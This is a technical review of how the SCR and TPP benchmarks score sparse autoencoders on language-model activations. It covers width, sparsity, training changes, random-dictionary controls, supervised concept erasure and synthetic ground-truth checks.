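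Karvonen and colleagues also consider a simpler explanation, that the fixed budget puts wide SAEs at a disadvantage. Twenty latents are 0.5% of an SAE with 4,096 latents but 0.03% of one with 65,536. To test this, they compared SCR at widths of 16,000 and 65,000 for every budget from 5 to 500 latents. They report that SAEs without a hierarchy still scored worse at the larger width, and conclude that splitting or absorption may be causing poor isolation.

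The test is less decisive than it sounds because it compares both widths at the same N, so the evaluator still deletes only about a quarter as large a share of the wider SAE's latents. A direct test would increase N along with the width, for example by comparing N = 5 at 16,000 latents with N = 20 at 65,000. Karvonen and colleagues ran both values of N, so they could make this comparison without new experiments.

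The other reason is that splitting and a fixed budget are hardly rival explanations. The budget matters relative to the number of latents that carry the concept, not the total number, since most latents have nothing to do with gender. If the number that carry the concept grows with width, that is splitting. Both explanations therefore predict that a large enough budget would close the gap. Absorption predicts otherwise, because even a larger budget can remove the absorbed part of a concept only at the expense of other concepts. A decline that persists at large budgets would be better evidence for absorption than for splitting.

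The paper is also inconsistent about which SAEs got worse with width. The text describes Matryoshka as the only type whose disentanglement improved, but the caption of the chart showing the test across budgets says ReLU SAEs improved too, despite having the lowest scores overall. The text and the caption may partly describe different data, since the main scaling results start at 4,000 latents and average over L0 values from 40 to 200. That can't explain the whole conflict, because the text cites the same chart as evidence that SAEs without a hierarchy got worse, and ReLU SAEs have no hierarchy.

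If the caption is right, absorption can't be the whole explanation either, because it increased with width in ReLU SAEs and should have lowered their SCR scores. Perhaps some other problem lowered the scores of the narrower ReLU SAEs and became less severe with width. The safest conclusion is that SCR declined with width for most types other than Matryoshka, but the suite's results don't establish why.

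The amount of training each latent receives is another possible cause. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of all widths on the same number of tokens. At an L0 of 80, an average latent fires about 9.8 million times during training in an SAE with 4,096 latents, but only about 610,000 times in one with 65,536, so the wider SAE's latents may have had less to learn from. Most scores were close to their final values after 50 million tokens, which suggests this effect is small, but Karvonen and colleagues checked this only for TopK and ReLU SAEs with 16,000 latents.

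### The opposite problem in narrow SAEs

Making SAEs narrower has its own drawback, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (*Feature Hedging*, 2025) call feature hedging. It happens when an SAE has too few latents for the concepts in the data. If two concepts tend to occur together and only one has a latent, that latent will absorb some of the other concept's direction, because this lowers the reconstruction error.

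A small calculation shows why. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be directions of length one at right angles, and suppose that $f_2$ is present in 20% of the cases in which $f_1$ is, and never without it. An SAE with a single latent, which adds the same vector whenever $f_1$ is present, has these average squared errors in those cases:

$$\text{adding } f_1:\; 0.2 \times 1 = 0.20, \qquad \text{adding } f_1 + 0.2 f_2:\; 0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.16$$

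The mixed latent reconstructs better but no longer represents a single concept. In the paper's toy experiment with these frequencies, the trained latent contained about a quarter as much of $f_2$ as of $f_1$. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this mixing, because the mixed latent fires no more often than the pure one.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked whether the old decoder directions moved along the new ones more than they would by chance. Hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but some remained at 65,536. Widening an SAE reduces hedging but worsens absorption, so no width avoids both.

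Matryoshka SAEs are especially prone to hedging because each inner level has to work as a narrow SAE. Chanin and colleagues therefore varied how much the inner levels count in training. They used Gemma-2-2B SAEs with five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and set each level's weight to a fixed multiple of the next larger level's weight. A multiplier of 0 produces an ordinary SAE, and 1 produces a standard Matryoshka SAE. They trained ten SAEs per multiplier, each with a different random seed. TPP scores peaked at a multiplier of about 0.75, which gives the innermost level about a third of the outermost level's weight. As measured by TPP, a compromise between absorption and hedging therefore isolated concepts better than either extreme.

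SCR scores, however, were better at higher multipliers. Chanin and colleagues say that the two tests should measure the same thing and that they do not fully understand why the results differ.

### Where the two scores disagree

The two tests also differed on sparsity in SAEBench. TPP scores were highest at an L0 above 400, while SCR scores were highest at moderate values. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that when few latents can fire, each has to combine several concepts, which makes it harder to delete one concept cleanly. This would explain the TPP result, but the same problem should also lower SCR scores, which did not show the same pattern.

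The tests may differ in how heavily they penalise mixed latents. SCR measures damage to only one other attribute, such as profession. A broad latent can score well if ablating it removes a lot of information about gender, even if this also removes information about, say, family life. TPP measures damage to four other probes, all for related classes, so a latent that mixes related concepts is more likely to lower the score. This would explain both disagreements, because giving the inner levels more weight makes latents broader and more mixed, and lowering L0 also makes them more mixed. Nobody has tested this explanation. A simple check would be whether the lower TPP scores come from larger side effects or from weaker effects on the targeted probes.

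This disagreement affects which SAE someone would choose. Karvonen and colleagues found that a low L0 often makes latents easier for people to interpret, and they recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. Someone who chose by TPP alone would pick an SAE with several times as many active latents, well outside the range where earlier work found the most interpretable ones.

### Gains from changes to training

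*Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2026) reports some of the largest gains on both scores. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and an SAE trained to minimise squared error mainly fits the high-variance directions. Whitening rotates and rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. The SAE learns from the whitened activations, and its output is converted back to the original space before the reconstruction error is computed.

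They tested this on the same layers as SAEBench, with two widths per model. Their settings give 12 pairs of ReLU SAEs and 8 pairs of TopK SAEs, each with and without whitening. The table shows averages at N = 20:

| SAE type | SCR before | SCR after | TPP before | TPP after | Variance explained before | Variance explained after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.813 | 0.772 |
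| TopK | 0.311 | 0.304 | 0.141 | 0.152 | 0.837 | 0.794 |

The paper's headline result is a 372% increase in TPP for ReLU SAEs, but the percentage is so high mainly because the starting score was close to zero. The absolute increase was about 0.08. Even with whitening, ReLU SAEs scored below TopK SAEs without it, and whitening didn't significantly change either score for TopK SAEs. Whitening therefore closed only part of the gap between the two designs. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that some newer SAE types may owe part of their advantage to a similar effect on training.

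Sparsity could also explain part of the ReLU result. The comparison matches ReLU SAEs by sparsity penalty, not L0, and the penalty applies in the whitened space, where the same strength can leave a different number of latents active. Since TPP rises with L0 in SAEBench, a change in L0 alone could raise the score. The TopK SAEs had a fixed L0 before and after whitening and showed no significant change. Plotting the ReLU scores against L0 would show whether sparsity contributed, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing SAEs at several sparsities for this reason.

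*Aligned Training* (2026) introduces a training method meant to make latents better and more stable, and reports SCR across sparsities for SAEs with 65,000 latents. On Pythia-160M, the method beat standard training at every sparsity. On Gemma-2-2B, standard training was marginally better up to an L0 of about 110, and the new method was increasingly better above that. At the sparsities most people use, then, whether the method helps depends on the model, as it did for Matryoshka SAEs, though here the advantage was more consistent on the smaller model.

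Comparing SAE scores between papers is riskier than comparing them within one paper, because the probe settings may differ. Besides the batch size, Chanin mentions that the penalty on the probe's weights affects the scores.

### Changing the model under a fixed SAE

The scores can also show whether an SAE still works after someone alters the language model. In their pruning experiments, Gupte and colleagues removed half of each model's weights and reused SAEs trained on the intact models. The crudest method, magnitude pruning, removes the smallest weights. Wanda also considers how strong the inputs to each weight usually are. The scores are for N = 10:

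| Model and layers | SCR intact | SCR magnitude | SCR Wanda | TPP intact | TPP magnitude | TPP Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layers 0–8 | 0.171 | 0.113 | 0.149 | 0.027 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layers 9–17 | 0.305 | 0.130 | 0.240 | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.030 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layers 18–25 | 0.389 | 0.319 | 0.374 | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.052 |
| Gemma-2-9B, all layers | 0.324 | 0.231 | 0.292 | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.041 |
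| Pythia-70M, all layers | 0.073 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.051 | 0.042 | 0.041 |
| Mistral-7B, three layers | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.381 | 0.050 | 0.021 | 0.046 |

Gupte and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to how far pruning moves the activations. If pruning changes a layer's weights by $\Delta W$, its output for an input $x_{\text{in}}$ moves by $\Delta W x_{\text{in}}$, and they prove that the average squared length of this shift limits how much worse the SAE's reconstruction can get. Magnitude pruning keeps $\Delta W$ small but doesn't take the inputs into account, so it can remove small weights that multiply large inputs. The bound doesn't cover SCR or TPP, but on the Gemma models both scores mostly follow the expected order.

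They also conclude that the middle layers are the most vulnerable. For SCR this is clearly true of magnitude pruning, which lowered the score by 57% in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and by 18% in the late ones. But it lowered TPP slightly more in the late layers (83%) than in the middle ones (79%). The two tests differ more sharply on the other models. On Mistral-7B, magnitude pruning left SCR unchanged but more than halved TPP. On Pythia-70M, it nearly eliminated SCR but lowered TPP by only about a sixth. Whether a pruned SAE appears intact or broken can therefore depend on which score is used.

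The scores for the intact model also rise with depth, more than doubling from the early to the late layers of Gemma-2-2B. Each layer has its own probes, and the late layers may encode profession or gender in a form that is easier to remove, so the higher scores need not mean that the late SAEs isolate concepts better. For the same reason, a drop in score after pruning may partly reflect a change in the probes, not just in how well the SAE fits.

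*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* applies the tests to models that learn from their own output. Over five generations, the researchers trained each model only on text from its predecessor and trained a control model on the same amount of real text. By the last generation, perplexity on real text (a measure of how badly a model predicts it) was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia-160M and 1.46 times for Gemma-2-2B.

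*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* reports lower SCR scores than the control for Pythia at most ablation budgets. Briefly retraining the SAE on the new activations restored most of its reconstruction accuracy but did not consistently restore SCR. The difference in TPP stayed near zero or changed sign. On Gemma, the loss in SCR appeared in later generations and was generally larger in deeper layers, while TPP again showed no clear pattern. The researchers trained each series of models only once, so the results might differ with another random seed, especially for TPP.

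### Good latents or a good match to the labels

When the model, layer, probes and budget are the same, a higher SCR score shows that deleting N latents repaired a particular set of biased probes better. This is useful to anyone who wants to remove the attributes that biased them. Concluding that the SAE has found the model's own concepts more accurately also requires assuming that those concepts roughly match the labels.

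*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) compares SAEs trained end-to-end throughout, on 500 million tokens, with SAEs trained in the ordinary way and end-to-end only for the last 25 million. The loss in end-to-end training depends partly on how much the model's next-word predictions change when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation, which should push the SAE towards whatever the model uses. The two groups preserved the model's predictions about equally well, but the SAEs trained end-to-end throughout had notably lower SCR and TPP scores.

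Karvonen offers two explanations. The first is a flaw in the training. Ordinary training shuffles activations from many texts, while end-to-end training has to process whole passages, so each batch contains many related tokens, which may produce worse latents. In a partial check, he made the batches 16 times larger during a short end-to-end stage, and the scores hardly changed. That counts somewhat against this explanation, but he did not repeat the check for full end-to-end training. The second explanation is that these SAEs describe the model's computation more faithfully, and that this computation is more entangled than human categories.

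The short end-to-end stage also had mixed effects. When Karvonen applied it to SAEs from the SAEBench suite, SCR and TPP fell for ReLU SAEs and rose for TopK SAEs, and the TopK gains were larger when he picked the best N for each SAE. In the comparison with full end-to-end training, the same kind of stage lowered both scores modestly. It made the model's predictions more accurate in all these cases, whether the scores rose or fell.

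More SCR or TPP runs could not show which of the two explanations for full end-to-end training's low scores is correct, because both predict low scores. Telling them apart would require knowing which concepts the activations contain, independently of the labels and of any SAE.

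## Control experiments: scrambled, random and other dictionaries

A dictionary is any set of directions for rewriting activations, and it is easy to build one that doesn't match a model's concepts. If a dictionary of random directions scores well on SCR or TPP, a good score is weak evidence that an SAE has found anything. A separate comparison, between SAEs and simpler dictionaries, shows whether SAE training adds anything the two tests can detect.

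### Scrambled and random SAEs

Chanin ran the most basic controls on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One broken version had its decoder directions shuffled among the latents, so that the latent for "she" might add the direction for commas. The other had random weights and a single firing threshold, tuned to give an L0 of 124.5, almost the same as the original's 124.7. Chanin ran every test three times with different random seeds. The table gives the mean and spread:

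| Test | Intact SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE, same L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 ± 0.025 | −0.002 ± 0.039 | −0.002 ± 0.001 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 ± 0.029 | 0.004 ± 0.008 | 0.002 ± 0.004 |
| Editing single facts (RAVEL) | 0.697 ± 0.004 | 0.290 ± 0.002 | 0.291 ± 0.002 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 ± 0.004 | 0.857 ± 0.005 | 0.744 ± 0.008 |
| Describing latents | 0.790 ± 0.010 | 0.790 ± 0.005 | 0.694 ± 0.012 |

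Chanin used only the four biography pairs for SCR to save computing time, so the intact SAE scored 0.208 here, compared with 0.287 on the full test.

Both broken SAEs scored about zero on SCR and TPP, as they should. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any probe, so deleting it barely changes the probe's output. Shuffling directions among latents has a similar effect, because a latent that fires more for women will rarely receive a direction that affects the gender probe.

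The shuffled SAE's deletions still affected the biased probe. Its SCR score averaged zero but varied by about 0.04 between runs, far more than the random SAE's, probably because some deletions helped the probe by luck and others hurt it.

The SCR result is clear, but the TPP result is less certain than Chanin suggests in calling the drop "well outside reseed noise". The intact SAE's spread of 0.029 is more than half its mean of 0.046. If the ± figures are standard deviations, an ordinary t-test on three runs each finds no significant difference at the 95% level between the intact SAE and either broken one. The drop is probably real, since both controls scored near zero and theory predicts it. Repeating the control at a larger N, where TPP scores are higher, would give a firmer answer.

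Sparse probing and the descriptions of latents use only the encoder, so shuffling the decoder did not affect them. The random SAE scored 0.744 on sparse probing, where guessing gives 0.5, so someone could mistake it for a weak but genuine SAE. SCR and TPP are clearer here because a score near zero is hard to misread.

These controls show that the two scores depend on a match between when a latent fires and what it adds to the reconstruction. But the controls are easy to pass, because an SAE with separate latents for "she" and "her" but none for gender would pass them too.

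### SAEs with one random half

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs that were only partly random, on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. In one version they froze the decoder at random values, in another the encoder, and they trained the rest as usual. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

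These SAEs did surprisingly well. On sparse probing, a BatchTopK SAE with a frozen decoder and a fully trained one both scored 0.70 at an L0 of 225. On RAVEL, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74 at an L0 of 160 or more, while the frozen-decoder version scored 0.57 to 0.62 and the soft-frozen version scored up to 0.78. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

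Their four measures (reconstruction, descriptions of latents, sparse probing and RAVEL) do not include SCR or TPP, so the conclusion may not extend to either test. RAVEL is the closest of the four, since it also changes latents and checks for side effects. But it trains a mask to choose which latents to swap, with no fixed limit on how many, so a concept spread over hundreds of latents need not be a problem. SCR and TPP delete only a small number of latents, so such spreading would lower their scores.

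An SAE with a fully frozen decoder should therefore do badly on both tests when only a few latents are deleted. Its directions are all random, so it has to build the gender direction out of small contributions from many latents, and deleting 10 or 20 would leave most of the signal.

The soft-frozen version might do much better, because its directions can still align with concepts. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. This is about 30 times the overlap of a typical random direction. Deleting such a latent would remove much of the concept, and removing the random part along with it would hardly affect any probe. Good SCR and TPP scores for soft-frozen SAEs would therefore not show that the tests give random dictionaries high scores. The frozen decoder is the better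 control and would be easy to run.

### An untrained SAE that scored fairly well

Unlike the other random dictionaries, the untrained Standard SAE from the 2024 experiments on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B did fairly well on TPP without the language-model judge.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute this result to the SAE's density. About 9,000 of its 18,432 latents fired on each token, close to the half expected from random weights and a ReLU. The activation vector has far fewer than 9,000 dimensions.

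They don't explain how density leads to a good score, but the way TPP selects latents may be the reason. It chooses from thousands of random directions that fire all the time, and a few will point slightly towards the target probe by chance. The best 50 of 18,432 random directions would have a cosine of roughly 0.07 with the probe, more than three times the typical value. Ablating each one removes only a little of the signal, but the effects on the target probe add up, while the effects on the other probes are closer to random.

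Chanin's random SAE scored zero and had only about 125 active latents per token (L0), which fits this explanation. But Chanin also deleted 10 latents instead of 50 and used a different layer, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of density. Scoring random SAEs at several values of L0, with everything else fixed, would isolate it.

The judge would have rejected most of these latents, because the passages on which a random latent fires share no concept. SAEBench dropped the judge and so lost this protection. The extreme case hardly matters in practice, since nobody is likely to publish an SAE with an L0 of 9,000, but a milder form might matter. TPP scores in SAEBench were highest at an L0 above 400, and part of that rise could come from having more active latents to select from rather than from better isolation.

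### SAEs trained on a random model

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues also tested SAEs trained on an untrained language model. They trained two sets of TopK SAEs on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, one using the trained model and the other using the same model with its initial random weights. Each SAE had about 16,000 latents. The random model has learned nothing about professions, so any concept its SAEs appear to represent must come from the text itself.

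On SCR and sparse probing, the SAEs from the finished model scored significantly higher. On TPP, the SAEs from the random model scored higher.

Karvonen and colleagues warn against treating this as a fault in TPP. They point out that TPP measures changes in accuracy within one model, and that probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy, so comparing the two models may be misleading.

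The warning is fair, but a lower starting accuracy doesn't obviously explain the result. On the sparse-probing tasks, ordinary probes reached 94% on the finished model and 84% on the random one. If the TPP probes were similar, those on the random model had less accuracy to lose, which should have lowered its score. But a weaker probe also gets more texts right by a narrow margin, so a small deletion changes more of its answers, which should have raised the score. Lower starting accuracy explains the result only if the second effect was larger, which Karvonen and colleagues don't show.

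The random model's SAEs may have isolated individual words. An untrained model represents each token by a random vector, and random vectors are almost at right angles to each other, so an SAE can easily give each common word its own latent. Deleting the latents for "dental" and "teeth" would then damage only the dentist probe. In a trained model, related words have related directions, which makes it harder to damage one probe without damaging others. If this explanation is right, TPP correctly measured isolation, but the SAEs had isolated words rather than concepts the model had learned.

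The SCR result counts against this explanation. Gender in the biographies also depends on a few common words, so the random model's SAEs should have done well on SCR too, at least when the evaluator deletes gender. Reporting the targeted and untargeted losses separately would help, because the random model should show unusually small untargeted losses if common words are the reason, and unusually large targeted losses if narrow margins are.

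Whichever explanation is right, a high TPP score can't show that an SAE has found concepts the model learned in training. Comparisons between SAEs on the same model are more reliable, because the SAEs share probes and starting accuracies.

### Principal components as latents

Every SAEBench chart includes a baseline from principal component analysis (PCA). Karvonen and colleagues fitted PCA to 200 million activation vectors and treated each component as a latent. The encoder measures how much of each component an activation contains, and the decoder adds the components back together. This reconstructs activations perfectly but isn't sparse, because almost all components are active on every token.

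The PCA baseline tests whether sparsity matters. PCA finds directions along which activations vary a lot, but it isn't designed to give each concept its own direction. If deleting 20 PCA components worked as well as deleting 20 SAE latents, a sparse dictionary would have no advantage for removing spurious correlations.

Karvonen and colleagues plot PCA's scores but do not discuss its results on SCR or TPP. They say baseline methods beat SAEs on several of the suite's tasks but do not list them. For sparse probing, they report that the SAEs' lead over PCA grew as the number of latents rose from one to five. SAE latents were also much easier to describe than PCA components.

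Zeroing works slightly differently for PCA, so the comparison is uneven. The PCA baseline subtracts the mean activation first, so zeroing a component sets it to its average on general text. Zeroing SAE latents can cause a shared shift in a probe's outputs, which the PCA baseline partly avoids. An SAE that only tied with PCA might therefore separate concepts better than its score suggests.

### A dictionary that needs no training

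Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, ran TPP on a dictionary that requires no training. Their method, Bag of Dims, uses only the sign of each entry in an activation vector. A concept's pattern consists of the entries where the tokens for that concept tend to share a sign, together with those signs.

The method finds patterns without labels. It takes a token such as "France", collects the tokens with the most similar signs, and sorts them into clusters, such as capitals and neighbouring countries. In one layer of Gemma 3-4B, it found 422,645 patterns, with a median of 44 entries each. On a version of the model with random weights, it found none of the 175 concepts the researchers looked for, so the patterns depend on what the model has learned.

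A pattern has no activation to set to zero. Nalagatla and colleagues therefore estimated how much of the chosen patterns each activation vector contained, using least squares, and subtracted that amount. Because TPP favours larger edits, they then rescaled the edit to match the size of the one made with a Gemma Scope SAE for the same layer. The table shows averages over three datasets with three random seeds each:

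| N | Bag of Dims | SAE | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.016 | −0.015 ± 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.019 | −0.018 ± 0.013 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.015 | −0.004 ± 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.013 | +0.002 ± 0.006 |
| 20 | 0.022 | 0.023 | −0.001 ± 0.009 |
| 50 | 0.044 | 0.027 | +0.018 ± 0.017 |

The SAE led only at budgets of one and two. At the usual TPP budgets of 10 and 20, training an SAE brought no measurable advantage. Bag of Dims' lead at N = 50 is weak evidence, because the interval only just excludes zero and the table contains six comparisons. The nine results behind each row also come from only three datasets, so they are not fully independent.

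The SAE's lead at small budgets still matters for completeness, since deleting a single SAE latent had some effect while deleting a single sign pattern had none. But the SAE hardly improved with more deletions, rising from 0.016 at N = 1 to 0.027 at N = 50. Chanin measured 0.138 at N = 50 for a Gemma Scope SAE of similar width on Gemma-2-2B. The figures aren't directly comparable because the models, layers and probes differ, but Bag of Dims may have tied with an SAE that was performing poorly.

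Two features of the setup favour Bag of Dims. It had about 26 times as many patterns to choose from as the SAE had latents, which makes it easier to find some that fit a given class. Its patterns also came from the SAE's own layer. Patterns from the model's output weights scored 0.01 to 0.03 lower at every budget, a large drop when most of the scores are below 0.03. However, rescaling the edits may have lowered Bag of Dims' scores at some budgets, if its edits would otherwise have been larger.

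A method with no training can reach a TPP score of about 0.02, so small differences at that level should be given little weight. This result comes from one SAE on one model, so it can't show that training is useless for isolating concepts.

### Supervised erasure

No published work appears to have scored LEACE, or any other method that erases a concept using labels, on SCR or TPP. Scores for such a method would show how much of the possible improvement an SAE achieves. The closest results use the same biographies but different classifiers and measures.

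*LEACE* (2023) tests the method on biographies represented by BERT, an older language model. After the edit, a linear classifier could recover gender no better than chance. The profession classifier also became less biased. The correlation between the share of women in a profession and the gap in how often the classifier recognised women and men in it fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) compares LEACE with two other linear methods, SAL and SPLICE, on all 28 professions. The figures below are for a classifier that was not retrained after the edit, as in SCR. The last column is the gap between how often it recognised men and women in the same profession:

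| Method | Accuracy (%) | Gap between men and women (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 81.31 | 14.20 |
| SAL | 78.35 | 13.26 |
| LEACE | 81.07 | 12.12 |
| SPLICE | 81.11 | 12.36 |

LEACE lowered accuracy by only a quarter of a point, so removing gender did little damage to the information about profession. It also narrowed the gap by only about two points. These classifiers were trained on ordinary data, in which gender only weakly predicts profession, so they had much less bias to remove than SCR's probes. The figures can't be converted into SCR scores.

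Running LEACE on SCR would be simple and fair, since SCR already uses gender labels to choose latents. The evaluator would have to fit LEACE on balanced data, because the gender and profession labels coincide in the biased set and LEACE would erase both. After the edit, no linear probe's average output would differ between men and women, so the biased probe would probably come close to the oracle's accuracy. A supervised method may also need to remove very few dimensions. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) reports that removing a single direction from a set of word vectors hid gender from every linear classifier, although nonlinear ones still recovered it with over 90% accuracy. SCR and TPP use only linear probes, so they would miss information that only nonlinear classifiers can recover, whether the edit used LEACE or an SAE.

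TPP would gain more from the comparison because it has no equivalent of SCR's oracle. Erasing "accountant" with LEACE would reduce the accountant probe to chance accuracy. The accuracy lost by the other four probes would show how much damage is unavoidable when related professions share features, which would provide a baseline for an SAE's side effects. So far, the only known upper reference point for TPP comes from synthetic data, for which Chanin could build a perfect dictionary.

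## Synthetic data: do the scores track a known right answer?

Nobody can list a language model's true concepts, but researchers can write a program that builds activation vectors from features they chose. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides such a program. Chanin then used it to check whether SAEs that recover the features better score higher on SCR and TPP.

### How the synthetic activations are built

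The standard model has 16,384 features. Each is a direction $f_i$ of length one in a space of 768 dimensions, and an activation vector is the sum of the features present in a sample:

$$x = \sum_i c_i f_i + b$$

The strength $c_i$ is zero for most features, and $b$ is a fixed offset. About 34 features are present in an average sample. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the features four properties that they expect real ones to have:

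- Frequencies fall off steeply. The commonest features have a base rate of 40% of samples and the rarest 0.05%.
- There are far more features than dimensions, so directions overlap. The average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour, which they estimate is what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.
- Some features tend to occur together. The program draws one random number per feature, with weak correlations between the numbers, and a feature fires if its number passes a threshold set by its frequency.
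- 10,880 of the features form 128 family trees, with four children for every feature above the bottom level. A child can fire only if its parent does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and at most one of four siblings can fire at a time.

The recommended SAE for this data has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. SAEs on language models are presumably also too narrow for everything the model represents, so an SAE here is subject to both absorption and hedging.

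### Two measures of recovery

Because the features are known, a program can compare an SAE with them directly. The ground-truth match, GT-MCC, pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages over the $L$ latents:

$$\text{GT-MCC} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \lvert d_j \cdot f_{m(j)} \rvert$$

Here $d_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$ and $f_{m(j)}$ is the feature paired with it. A perfect match scores 1. Random directions would score around 0.15 rather than 0, because with so many features to choose from, any direction lies fairly close to one of them.

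GT-F1 measures whether latents fire at the right times. It treats each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature. Precision $P$ is the share of the latent's firings in which the feature is present, and recall $R$ is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. The two combine as

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and GT-F1 is the average over latents. A latent that fires on 100 samples, 80 of which contain its feature, has a precision of 0.8. If the feature appears in 160 samples altogether, recall is 0.5 and $F_1$ is about 0.62.

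The documentation for Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench* gives results for five types of SAE at an L0 of 25, which is about how many of the 4,096 commonest features are present in a sample. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which have not come up so far, choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next:

| SAE type | GT-MCC | GT-F1 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
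| Matryoshka | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| JumpReLU | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Standard | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

Ordinary probes trained on the same activations reached an average $F_1$ of 0.97, so the features can be recovered from the activations. Matching Pursuit reconstructed activations best but recovered features poorly, which shows that reconstruction can be a misleading measure of quality.

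The table also gives some indirect support for SCR and TPP, because GT-MCC ranks Matryoshka SAEs first and Standard SAEs last, as both tests do on Gemma-2-2B. This support is limited because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a hierarchy into the data, and Matryoshka SAEs were designed for hierarchies. A direct check requires running SCR and TPP on SAEs whose GT-MCC is known.

### SCR and TPP without text

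Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic activations, one for each combination of the five SAE types and seven L0 values from 15 to 45. Their GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. He added three degraded versions of a JumpReLU SAE, similar to the scrambled and random SAEs he tried on Gemma, and one perfect dictionary. The perfect dictionary's decoder directions are those of the 4,096 most common features, and each latent fires exactly when its feature is present, with the same strength.

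For TPP, four sibling features replace the professions. Siblings never fire together, just as each biography has only one profession. Chanin used 60 groups of four and trained a probe for each sibling. In 30 groups, all four siblings are among the 4,096 most common features. He calls these "in-SAE" because he assumes that an SAE of width 4,096 learns roughly those features. The other 30 groups contain only rarer features and serve as a negative control, because a test of SAE quality shouldn't depend on features that the SAE was too narrow to learn.

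For SCR, each task pairs a target $T$ with a spurious attribute $S$ from a different family tree. Both $T$ and $S$ can be either a single feature or "one of these two features", since a human concept may cover more than one of a model's features. The biased probe's training samples contain both $T$ and $S$ or neither. Chanin kept a pair only if each of the four combinations (both, neither, only $T$, only $S$) occurred at least 100 times in a pool of 60,000 activations. This requirement left 9, 11 and 12 pairs in three random draws. It also ruled out a negative control for SCR, because the rarer features almost never occur together.

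### Correlations with the right answer

Chanin compared the order in which each test ranks the 35 SAEs with their order by GT-MCC and by GT-F1. A rank correlation of +1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated:

| Test | Compared with | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | GT-MCC | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| SCR | GT-F1 | +0.41 | −0.34 | −0.42 |
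| TPP, in-SAE features | GT-MCC | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, in-SAE features | GT-F1 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.49 |
| TPP, rarer features | GT-MCC | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
| TPP, rarer features | GT-F1 | −0.03 | +0.36 | +0.25 |

Not all of these correlations differ reliably from zero. With 35 SAEs, chance can produce correlations up to about 0.33 in either direction. In his sweep over ablation budgets, Chanin used only 15 of the SAEs for SCR at N = 100 and for TPP at N = 100 and 500, which raises the limit to about 0.52 in those cases.

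SCR does reasonably well at N = 10. Its correlation stays positive up to N = 20, which SAEBench uses for its headline scores, and falls to −0.31 at N = 50. By N = 500, better SAEs clearly score worse. That N is extreme for these SAEs, since 500 latents are 12% of the total and more than ten times as many as fire on a sample. On an SAE with 65,000 latents, 500 would be less than 1%. We therefore can't assume that the sign changes at the same N on language models, but the fact that it changes is a serious problem for the test, because nobody knows how to set N.

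TPP has the opposite pattern. Its scores are unrelated to GT-MCC at N = 10 and track it better as the budget grows. But at every budget, they track GT-MCC better on the rarer features than on those the SAEs were supposed to have learned. Chanin suspects that TPP scores reflect some mixing between learned and unlearned features rather than SAE quality.

The two kinds of group are less distinct than their labels suggest. All the TPP groups come from the bottom level of the family trees, and the three levels above it contain the 2,688 most common tree features (128 + 512 + 2,048). The in-SAE groups therefore come from the rarest third of the features that a 4,096-latent SAE is assumed to learn, and some of the 35 SAEs may have had no latents for them. Counting the tested siblings that had a matching latent in each SAE would show how much this matters.

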